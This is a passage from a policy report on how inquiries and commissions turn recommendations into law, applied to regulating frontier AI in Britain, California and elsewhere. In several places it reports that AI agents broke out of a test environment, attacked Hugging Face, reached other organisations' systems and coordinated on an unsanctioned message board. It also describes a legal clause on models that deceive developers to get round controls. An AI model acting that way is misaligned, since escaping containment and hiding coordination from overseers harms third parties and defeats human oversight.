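In AISI's example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that had been the best model when an inquiry began, the best model would manage tasks of about 37 minutes after six months and a little over three hours after eighteen. Even the quick banking commission took 17 months from its creation to the new law, and on the same trend task length would grow more than tenfold in that time. The trend would give more than 30,000-fold growth over the six years that Parliament took to act on Warnock's report, but it should not be extended that far.

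AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction, and small changes in the doubling time make a big difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research. At that rate, growth over eighteen months would be about ninefold, compared with less than fivefold under AISI's earlier estimate of eight months. But two models that AISI tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend implied.

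Longer tasks do not mean proportionally greater danger. AISI built these tasks as self-contained exercises, whereas a real company has people defending its network. Claims about what models cannot yet do go out of date quickly, and people who want to wait before regulating often rely on them. AISI's own figure for the growth rate changed from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. An inquiry that took evidence in November and reported in the spring would have published a rate that AISI had already abandoned.

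### The case for taking time

Some people think slowness was a strength of the Warnock process. In 2007 Baroness Hooper told the House of Lords that it had taken almost ten years and that this was "right and proper", because the law had lasted. Newton had defended the "rather leisurely" pace in 1988, arguing that open debate at every stage would produce a clear law that did not run ahead of public opinion. According to TIME, the technology policy writer Verity Harding draws lessons for AI from the history of IVF and embryo research in her book *AI Needs You*.

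The 14-day limit is the best evidence for this view. A US government advisory board proposed it in 1979, and Warnock's committee later made it famous. Almost every country that specifically permits embryo research now uses some version of it, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*.

But the limit lasted partly for reasons that have little to do with careful deliberation. In the 1980s scientists struggled to keep embryos alive in the laboratory, so 14 days was more than they needed. The limit also falls just before a change in the embryo. At around day 15 the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the body's layout, and after that the embryo can no longer become twins, as *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* explains. Once researchers learned to grow embryos for nearly two weeks, the debate reopened, and some scientists now want a limit of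 28 days.

An inquiry could try to find an equivalent limit for AI, one that is well beyond what current models can do and marks a change almost everyone recognises. That would be much harder without an agreed measure of danger, and developers would probably reach the limit in less than thirty years.

Waiting was also safer with embryo research than it is with frontier AI. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority to oversee the research until Parliament acted. Laboratories could ignore it, but none could harm thousands of strangers by doing so. Even so, in a 1988 debate the Labour MP Jo Richardson said the authority had shown that the medical profession could not control some of its members, and a Conservative MP urged the government to legislate as soon as possible because the science was moving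 so fast.

### Interim reports and standing inquiries

An inquiry can make recommendations before its final report. Tyrie's commission published five reports in six months. The December 2012 report proposed letting the regulator break up a bank that tried to get round the separation of ordinary deposits from investment banking, and ministers accepted this. They rejected other proposals, and the commission published a reply in March, on the day MPs first debated the bill. The reply included draft amendments that any MP could propose, written with help from a former government bill drafter. Tyrie thought no select or joint committee had done this before, according to Hansard's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013).

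An interim report could have given the US financial crisis commission a chance to influence the law. In January 2010 a House member introduced a bill to require a preliminary report by 15 June, but it never got past committee (LegiList, *To amend the Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009*, 2010). Even that report would have arrived only two weeks before the House voted on the final text. To be useful, the commission would have had to publish by late 2009, when it had barely started, and its members might have split then too.

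Interim reports commit an inquiry to conclusions before it has heard all the evidence. This matters less for frontier AI than for most subjects because some of the evidence will be out of date by the time the inquiry ends, but it is still a reason to leave disputed technical questions until later. Kenneth Hayne's interim report on the Australian banks worked well partly because it criticised the regulator for a habit he had already documented.

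A narrow question saves even more time. In May 2007 the British government published a draft bill to update the embryo law and asked a joint committee of MPs and peers to examine it. The committee heard 46 witnesses and reported by the start of August, according to White (2008), in *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill [HL]*. At AISI's rate, the length of cyber tasks would grow by only about 40% in that time. A committee can work that fast when someone else has already written the proposal. Britain has no draft frontier AI bill, so a committee would have to start at an earlier stage.

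Standing committees save time because they already have members and staff and can start at once. The Commons business committee published its AI report five weeks after questioning the companies. Standing committees can also save time by following up a temporary inquiry's work, as the Treasury Committee did in November 2014 when it reported on whether the government and regulators were carrying out Tyrie's recommendations.

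The Commons science committee did much the same for Warnock in 2005. It found the foundations of the 1990 Act sound, but concluded that the Act and its regulator were struggling to keep up with new technology. The health department then reviewed the law, and Parliament passed a revised Act in 2008. A standing committee can notice quickly that a law is out of date, but changing this one still took three years.

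### Which recommendations last

The 1990 Act is a useful test because it created a new institution and set many detailed rules. The institution, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, still licenses clinics and research, despite a government plan to merge it with another regulator. Some of the rules did not last nearly as long. In 1992 Parliament loosened those on disclosing information, which had proved too strict. In 2001 it widened the purposes for which scientists could do embryo research and passed a separate law against cloning babies.

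Ministers had expected some of this. Newton told MPs in 1988 that the Act should set out the authority's basic job, that regulations could adjust it, and that the authority should put the details in a code of practice. The joint committee of 2007 took a similar view of embryos that mix human and animal material. The government wanted to list the types that scientists might create, but the committee preferred a general definition that the regulator could apply to each new case.

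Tyrie's commission applied this principle to the leverage ratio, which limits how much banks can borrow against their own capital. It thought the government's planned minimum was probably too low, but it did not ask Parliament to write a higher figure into the Act. It recommended that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set the ratio instead of the Chancellor. The government wanted to wait until 2018 to give the committee that power, but did so in 2015.

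The recommendations on frontier AI most likely to last concern who has authority and what companies must disclose, because these don't depend on how capable the best model was when the inquiry took evidence. For example, a statute could give AISI a right to test models before release, require companies to report serious incidents and protect employees who speak to Parliament.

The wording of a law affects whether it still applies as AI advances. A law requiring a report whenever an AI system leaves its test environment or enters someone else's computers without permission would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, and it would also cover a much more capable model. A law that listed particular hacking techniques would miss new ones.

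Technical thresholds are much less likely to last. California's 2025 law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models below that threshold. For this reason, the law requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

A threshold based on test scores can also fail when the test becomes too easy. The longest task in AISI's cyber set takes an expert 12 hours, and by May 2026 the newest models completed nearly all the long tasks. A rule that applied to models above a certain score on that test would soon have been no use for distinguishing between leading models.

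An inquiry can recommend a threshold, but it should also say who may change it and how often they must review it. It would do better to spend its limited time on the regulator's powers, and to ask for them in its first report. A regulator that already has the authority can correct an outdated threshold in months. If it has to wait for a statute, even a well-designed rule may take effect after the incident it was meant to prevent.

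## What turns a report into law or agency practice

Commissioners cannot force anyone to act on a report, but how they run an inquiry may make action more likely. Mintrom, O'Neill and O'Connor (2020), in *Royal Commissions and Policy Influence*, examined three Australian royal commissions that led to major policy changes and tried to identify what their commissioners had done right.

### Three successful royal commissions

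IPAA's *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice*, an article for Australian public administrators, describes how the researchers chose cases from about 130 royal commissions held in the previous 50 years. They excluded commissions that had only investigated particular people or businesses. They wanted commissions that covered different decades and subjects, and that people regarded as successful in getting their recommendations implemented.

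They found that all three commissions described their subject in terms that were hard to oppose. Edward Woodward, who led an inquiry into Aboriginal land rights in 1973 and 1974, called recognizing those rights "the doing of simple justice" and presented his plan as the next step in a commitment the government had already made. The Labor government that appointed him introduced a bill in October 1975 but lost office weeks later. Its conservative successor then passed a land rights law for the Northern Territory that kept key elements of his plan.

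The commissioners also worked with groups that already cared about the subject. The inquiry into the Victorian bushfires of February 2009, which killed 173 people, live-streamed its hearings and held 26 community consultations. The state government accepted all but one of the inquiry's recommendations and committed more than A$900 million to them.

Finally, the commissioners thought about who would have to carry out their advice. The royal commission on child sexual abuse called institutions back to ask what they had changed since their first hearings. This helped it avoid repeating earlier proposals and see which ones were working. It addressed its 409 recommendations to churches and schools as well as governments.

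Mintrom and colleagues expected practical recommendations, but they did not expect the commissions to also specify how to monitor the results. The later commissions did this in more detail than Woodward had.

The researchers picked commissions with a reputation for success, which weakens their argument because they cannot show that unsuccessful ones behaved differently. The Kerner Commission on the American riots of 1967 also told a compelling story, but policy barely changed. The researchers already knew each inquiry's outcome when they judged its framing, which may have biased them in its favor.

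Governments also deserve some of the credit. Ministers had settled the most contested question, whether to recognise land rights, before Woodward started, and his terms of reference covered only how to do it. The bushfires had killed 173 people, so any Victorian government would have been under pressure to accept the commission's advice.

In The Conversation's *We studied 50 years of royal commissions*, Mintrom discusses a less successful case. He argues that the two aged care commissioners weakened their influence by disagreeing on some recommendations, which gave ministers more room to choose. The disagreement may have had that effect, but cost probably mattered more, since ministers also passed over the levy that both commissioners wanted.

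The three strategies are therefore better treated as hypotheses. Three more recent cases had more mixed results and give a better idea of what else a report needs.

### California's expert group

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before training and to be able to shut the models down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee the rules.

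Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models that were expensive to train, regardless of their use, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

Newsom asked three people to lead a group to advise on such rules: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, which CalMatters (2025) expected to be influential. It received more than 60 responses and published its final report on 17 June.

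*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that governments rely on what developers know about their own models but make sure outsiders can check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which the Senate passed 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At that point the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, both ideas from SB 1047.

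On 9 July Wiener amended SB 53 to require published safety plans and incident reports. Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, credited the new provisions to the expert group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto and 15 weeks after the final report. The British banking commission, another quick case, waited six months for its law.

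#### What the law kept and dropped

| What the group proposed | What SB 53 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety practices, security practices and test results | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework, and a summary of risks with each new model | Any standard that the framework must meet |
| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Developers report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the police or another authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Most incidents that cause no harm |
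| Broad protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Contractors |
| Outside experts assess models, with legal protection for doing so | Large developers disclose how far they used outside assessors | Compulsory audits and protection for independent researchers |
| Thresholds that officials can update, with computing power at most a first filter | The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a state department recommends changes each year | Power to change the threshold without passing a new law |
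| Disclosure of where training data comes from and how people use the models | Nothing | The whole proposal, although another California law covers training data |

Late amendments removed much of what is missing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that Wiener accepted to meet opponents' objections. The amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

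The law dropped outside assessment, one of the group's main proposals, even though supporters presented the law as the group's work. Newsom has since revived the proposal by signing SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

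The narrow definition of an incident may matter more. A developer must report theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or loss of control of a model, only if it causes death or injury. It must report that a catastrophic risk has materialised only if harm results. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion.

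The fourth kind of event does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the law's clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report it. The agents' unsanctioned message board might count as deceiving the company, and the test they were taking was about cybersecurity rather than deception. But a company's lawyers could reasonably argue otherwise. The group had advised starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports wouldn't drown out serious ones. Less than a year after Newsom signed the law, that advice already looked too cautious.

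#### How much the group changed

New York, whose governor had not appointed a similar group, gives a rough idea of what California might have done without its own. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the Assembly committee compared it with SB 53. Like SB 53, the New York bill required safety plans and incident reports, but it set a 72-hour deadline for the reports and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Most of the ideas in SB 53 had already appeared in SB 1047 or in developers' earlier promises, so they did not depend on the group.

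The group probably mattered more to Newsom, who could veto the bill. He had said he would accept regulation based on evidence and had chosen the people who would supply it, so rejecting a bill that followed their advice would have been awkward. Signing it also let him support Wiener's cause without admitting that his earlier veto had been a mistake.

Both sides of the legislative debate also drew on the report. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the bill put the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which wanted further changes, quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size, because SB 53 reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. This is close to what Tama means by a focal point. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of the law,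 includes a finding that the group had "recommended sound principles".

People who preferred SB 1047 can reasonably see the outcome as a defeat. SB 53 did not restore the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the state board, or the fines linked to the cost of training. The group had not argued against any of these, but its focus on transparency gave legislators a respectable smaller package to pass. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* reassured readers that SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI. Still, Newsom had already vetoed the larger bill, so the realistic alternative in 2025 was probably a weaker SB 53 or no law at all.

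Luck also played a part. In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and dropped it only days before Wiener expanded his bill. If the ban had passed, the same report could have had no effect on the law.

The group therefore deserves much credit for Newsom's signature, some for the transparency rules, and almost none for the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster, which were in the bill before the group reported. It could leave the drafting to others because Wiener already had a bill and wanted to use its advice, but most advisory inquiries have no such legislator.

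### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission solved that problem by including legislators among its members. Congress created it in 2018 to work out how the United States should defend itself against major cyberattacks. The commission published 82 recommendations on 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, so few people noticed. Congress still enacted 25 of them in a single law the following January, including one to create a National Cyber Director in the White House.

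Four of the 14 commissioners were serving legislators, two from each house, including both chairs, Senator Angus King (an independent from Maine) and Representative Mike Gallagher (a Wisconsin Republican). Another four were senior officials at agencies that would have to carry out the advice, and the remaining six came from outside government. The staff wrote more than 50 legislative proposals so that committees could copy the wording straight into bills.

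They used the annual defence authorisation act. Congress has passed one every year for decades, and members attach many other measures to it because they expect it to become law. King and Gallagher sat on the armed services committees that write the bill, so they could argue for the commission's proposals there. President Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to the commission, and Congress overrode the veto.

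This was an agenda commission, the kind that Tama found less likely to succeed. Both houses had already passed the bill when news broke on 13 December that Russian hackers had got into several federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds, so that shock cannot explain why the bill included the recommendations.

Including serving legislators on a commission doesn't always help, as Simpson-Bowles showed, but cybersecurity divided the parties much less than taxes and benefits did. The Solarium commission therefore offers some support for Baird's plan to put congressional leaders on an AI commission, provided that AI safety does not become a partisan issue first.

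The commission failed to persuade either house of Congress to create a single committee on cybersecurity. Members were reluctant to give up jurisdiction, as they had been after the 9/11 Commission.

A commission's recommendation can become law and still take years to come into force. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, as the commission had wanted. The duty starts only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues final rules, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. A law requiring companies to report AI incidents would probably face a similar delay unless the statute itself defines what they must report and when the duty begins.

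#### How agencies reversed some of the reforms

The commission closed in 2021, but its executive director, Mark Montgomery, continued the work with several commissioners in a private project called CSC 2.0. In its annual progress reports, the project rated 48% of the original 82 recommendations as fully implemented in 2024, but only 35% in October 2025.

CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025, and the State Department split up the cyber diplomacy office that the commission had recommended. The administration did most of the damage by cutting staff and reorganising offices, without asking Congress to repeal the laws behind the reforms.

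The people who produce this count benefit from drawing attention to unfinished work, and governments benefit from calling work finished. But the count continued after 2024, when the figures looked good, and a project meant mainly to celebrate the commission would have stopped then. Without the yearly count, the commission would still be known for the 25 recommendations enacted in 2021, and few people would know how much agencies had since undone.

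#### The National Security Commission on AI

The same 2018 law created Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also drafted legislation and used the defence bill to get it passed. This brought some early changes, such as moving the Pentagon's AI centre directly under the deputy defence secretary. But none of the commission's members was a serving legislator, and its largest requests needed a lot of money or new institutions.

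In its final report of March 2021, the commission asked the government to raise annual spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion by 2026. Senators repeated the figure in their 2024 AI roadmap, but Congress did not provide the money. The government also did not create the academy for training digital experts or the White House council on technology competition that the commission proposed.

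The commission's advice on computer chips fared better. It recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to stop China from buying the most advanced chip-making machines. The US government imposed broad controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, and the other two countries added their own restrictions in 2023. But American officials had already been pressing the Dutch government to block such sales before the commission reported, so the commission probably strengthened a policy the administration already favoured.

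The two commissions had similar drafting skills and could both use the defence bill to get proposals into law. The Solarium commission got more into law partly because some of its members sat in Congress and it asked for many small changes that fitted the bill. A commission on frontier AI could use the same bill for proposals on testing models with military uses or reporting attacks by AI agents. It would have more difficulty getting a general regulator approved, because that proposal would go to other committees with their own views.

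### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt inquiry had a sympathetic government and public anger on its side, and much of its advice concerned automated decisions. Under the scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare agency compared the benefits people had received with annual income figures from the tax office. If someone did not supply details of their actual pay, a computer divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

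A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The agency would tell her she had been overpaid, and she would have to prove otherwise. But the law based benefits on people's actual earnings in each fortnight. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people this way.

A court case stopped the scheme long before the royal commission started. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful, and a class action later won refunds. The Labor Party promised a royal commission and set one up after winning the 2022 election. In July 2023 its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

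Mintrom and colleagues would probably have predicted that Holmes's inquiry would succeed. She could describe an obvious injustice, which victims and welfare advocates had campaigned against for years. She also reported to ministers who had no reason to protect their opponents' record. In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of her proposals, in full or in principle, but it refused to repeal a provision that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests.

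#### What changed by 2026

The government moved fastest where it already had a plan. In October 2024 it replaced the tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions, a reform it had announced seven months before Holmes reported. The same legislation revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors how officials make decisions, as Holmes had recommended. This was a good response to the scandal, because tribunal members had repeatedly ruled against the debt calculations and officials had kept using them.

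Individual officials also faced consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, and it named two former department heads. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed its decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how it had handled the matter. These consequences may be the inquiry's strongest effect on agency practice, because most officials will remember the named department heads better than any recommendation.

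The proposals on automation moved much more slowly. Holmes wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. She also wanted an official body to monitor and audit these systems. When the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation in November 2024, 16 months after her report, it was still asking what the framework should contain.

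Her wording made this easier, because she recommended that the government "consider" legislation for the framework. Ministers could accept and carry out that recommendation without introducing a bill. Mintrom and colleagues stress that recommendations have to be politically acceptable, but a recommendation can be so easy to accept that it creates no commitment.

Some related rules came about in other ways. Since September 2024, a government policy on AI has required federal agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how the agencies use AI. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies when they use computers to make significant decisions about people. The privacy rule came out of a separate review, and the AI policy was partly a response to chatbots, so Holmes deserves only some of the credit for either.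 Neither gives anyone a new right to challenge an automated decision.

Parliament also moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that income apportionment, another method officials had long used to divide up people's income, had been unlawful. In 2025 Parliament made the method lawful retrospectively and offered limited payments to people affected. There were practical reasons for this, since the alternative was to recalculate a huge number of old debts. But a government that had accepted nearly all of a royal commission's advice still put administrative convenience first when a similar problem came up.

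Governments took up the changes that fitted existing plans and delayed the new law, which matches the counts of recommendations. This is a reason to doubt that a disaster involving AI would quickly lead to a general law. Robodebt had identifiable victims and a confirmed breach of the law, and the government had political reasons to act, but it only began consulting on automated decisions more than a year after the report.

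### Who checks afterwards

Royal commissions and US commissions disband when they report, so they need to arrange beforehand for someone else to complain if governments lose interest. The Victorian bushfires commission recommended an independent monitor, and the state parliament created the post by law in 2011. Neil Comrie, a former head of Victoria's police, took the post and reported publicly on which promises the government had kept.

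Other Australian inquiries have led to similar arrangements, with varying independence. The Inspector-General of Aged Care is a statutory official who can tell ministers that their reforms fall short, and has done so. After the child abuse commission, the federal government agreed to publish annual reports on its own progress. These reports are better than none, but the government is assessing itself, and the counts of royal commission recommendations show how generous such assessments can be.

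Monitoring cannot make up for a lack of political will. CSC 2.0 could report that agencies were undoing its reforms, but could not stop them. Still, a regular report gives journalists and opposition politicians a fixed date to ask questions, which is useful when the original scandal has faded.

California built this into SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with companies' names removed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology must advise legislators each year on whether the law still covers the right developers. The summaries may be too vague to reveal much. But if the first one contains no incidents for the year of the Hugging Face attack, legislators will have good reason to revisit the definition.

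British arrangements are weaker. In *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017), the Institute for Government counted 68 public inquiries since 1990 and found that select committees had fully followed up only six, and that no other body was responsible for doing so. In 2024, a House of Lords committee proposed a joint parliamentary committee to track what governments do about inquiry recommendations. The government agreed in 2025 to keep a public record of its responses, as the Grenfell Tower inquiry had requested. The record helps, but ministers and officials write it, so someone still has to question them.

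Select committees could do this for their own reports with little effort. They rarely do so regularly, because members prefer new subjects and follow-up hearings get less press coverage. The business committee, which is keeping its AI inquiry open, could set a date now for a follow-up hearing, perhaps a year after the government's reply is due, and publish its questions in advance. Officials would then expect to be questioned about what they had done.

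## What British and Australian inquiries into AI have changed so far

No British or Australian inquiry into AI has yet led to a law on frontier models. Westminster committees published five substantial reports on governing AI between August 2023 and November 2026, most of which recommended some form of binding rules. Ministers agreed in January 2025 that Britain needed a law, but they have not introduced one.

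### The Commons science committee, 2023–24

According to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks later. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government set out its policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, who would apply five general principles without a new statute.

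The committee's interim report, published on 31 August 2023, described twelve challenges for AI governance, ranging from bias and copyright to the possibility of AI threatening human life on a large scale. The committee asked for a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech that November. It warned that this was the last chance to legislate before a general election, and that otherwise a law was unlikely before late 2025.

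The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. The government replied to the committee nine days later, so it could only defend a decision ministers had already announced. The committee's warning about late 2025 proved too optimistic.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, six days after Rishi Sunak called an election. The committee said the next government should be ready to legislate if existing regulators could not cope, and that the £10 million ministers had set aside to help those regulators was clearly not enough.

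The committee's most useful finding concerned AISI. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By spring 2024, the press was reporting that some had not. These reports worried the committee, but it had not established which models AISI had failed to get. It asked the government to list the models AISI had tested, say whether the developers had changed anything as a result, and name any company that had refused access.

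This was a well-chosen request because ministers could have met it without legislation, and naming a company would have put some pressure on that company. But Parliament dissolved two days later and the committee ended with it, so nobody could press for an answer that summer.

The UK government replied to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report on 10 January 2025, seven and a half months after it was published (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025). By then Labour was in power and the committee had a new chair and mostly new members. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

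Ministers almost never accept requests for new laws, but a researcher coding the government's replies would have to record this as an acceptance. It also clearly shows why acceptance and implementation need separate columns.

The committee probably had little influence on the acceptance. Labour had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in its manifesto, which it published 16 days after the committee's report and must have drafted earlier.

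AISI's access to unreleased models improved for a while. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The committee's criticism may have helped, though both companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Access was still voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that it was under threat.

### The Lords report of February 2024

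The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) argued in its report on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reported that the committee considered "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" exaggerated. The committee was more worried about cyberattacks, terrorism and child sexual abuse material in the near term.

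It also wanted ministers to pay more attention to competition. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, it described a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

The peers opposed extensive legislation aimed only at language models because they thought the technology was too uncertain. People who cite their report against regulating frontier AI tend to leave out that the peers also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. The peers thought a catastrophe killing thousands of people in the UK was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out, and they asked the government to publish the warning signs it would look for.

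Those three years run out in February 2027, and no such catastrophe has happened so far. The advice about priorities has held up less well than the forecast, because AI agents have since broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. That makes it harder to treat loss of control as a distraction from near-term security. The July attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack of the kind the peers wanted ministers to worry about and a failure of containment, which they had ranked lower.

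Ministers replied in April in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024). They agreed that language models could change the world as much as the internet had, and defended the "pro-innovation" approach they had already chosen. The House of Lords did not debate the report until November 2024. In that debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), one peer criticised the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, for suggesting that governments should deal with large technology companies as if they were nation states.

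The Lords report seems to have changed very little. In February 2025, a year after the report, AISI dropped the word "safety" from its name and put more emphasis on crime and national security, roughly as the peers had recommended. But a different government made that change, soon after an American administration hostile to talk of AI safety took office, so the report is not the most likely explanation.

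### The bill that never appeared

The government discussed an AI bill for a long time but never published one. After Labour's manifesto promise, the King's Speech of July 2024 said that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation for the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill. That November, Kyle said he would legislate in 2025. The government's January reply to the science committee promised a consultation shortly.

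The consultation did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. That summer they were discussing a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the following session of Parliament. When that session opened in May 2026, the King's Speech again left AI out.

By then ministers had also changed their argument. In April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told an MP that Britain should regulate nearly all AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. This leaves room for special rules on a few frontier models, but it is far from the promise of January 2025. In a June debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety for fear of impeding growth.

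Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a second bill in November 2023, a private member's bill to create an AI authority. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell two weeks later when the parliamentary session ended for the election, and he reintroduced it in 2025. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support, so this one was never likely to change the law.

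The committees had very little leverage over any of this. The science committee could have asked about the consultation every few months, but it could not make the government publish it. The department that made the promise no longer exists under that name. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he gave responsibility for AI to a minister shared between the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department.

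### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published the next major report on 14 September 2026. Its inquiry began in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, dealt mostly with AI that people already encounter. The committee described deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found the law patchy. Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the others, so people can be left without protection.

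The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems. A council that buys a screening tool may not be able to find out how the model works, but can still be responsible for its mistakes. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counted 20 recommendations, including a duty on developers to investigate and prevent harm and a ban on systems that claim to infer people's emotions.

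The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that he wanted a single body to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

The government missed its 14 November deadline. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it replied on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. The committee had concluded that this arrangement was failing, so the reply effectively rejects its main argument. No change in law or practice has followed so far, which is unsurprising after a few weeks.

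The committee knew that some of its work was already out of date. It wrote that "no report can keep pace with the accelerating change created by AI" and said it might return to the subject. Being out of date mattered less than it would have for a report on frontier risks, because the committee's main complaint was about who is liable when a system harms someone, and that question doesn't depend on what the newest model can do.

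### "Guardrails for growth"

The business committee's report of 18 November 2026, which MPs wrote quickly after their October hearing, deals much more directly with frontier AI. The committee argued that economic growth depends on safety rules because people and businesses will not adopt AI they don't trust. Using OECD estimates, it said adoption could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

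This was a sensible way to address a government that cares most about growth, but the estimate covers the benefits of AI in general and does not show how much of that growth depends on regulation.

#### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten things missing from Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. *Definitions of harm and acceptable risk.* No law sets the level of risk at which a model is too dangerous, so each company decides for itself.
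2. *Legal access to models.* AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model for testing.
3. *Independent verification.* A company can claim that its model is safe without letting any outsider check.
4. *Controls on training and internal use.* A model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and Britain has no enforceable rules on containing one.
5. *Safety evidence before release.* Developers do not have to demonstrate that a model is safe before they put it on the market.
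6. *Incident reporting.* Developers have no general duty to tell the government when a model escapes their control.
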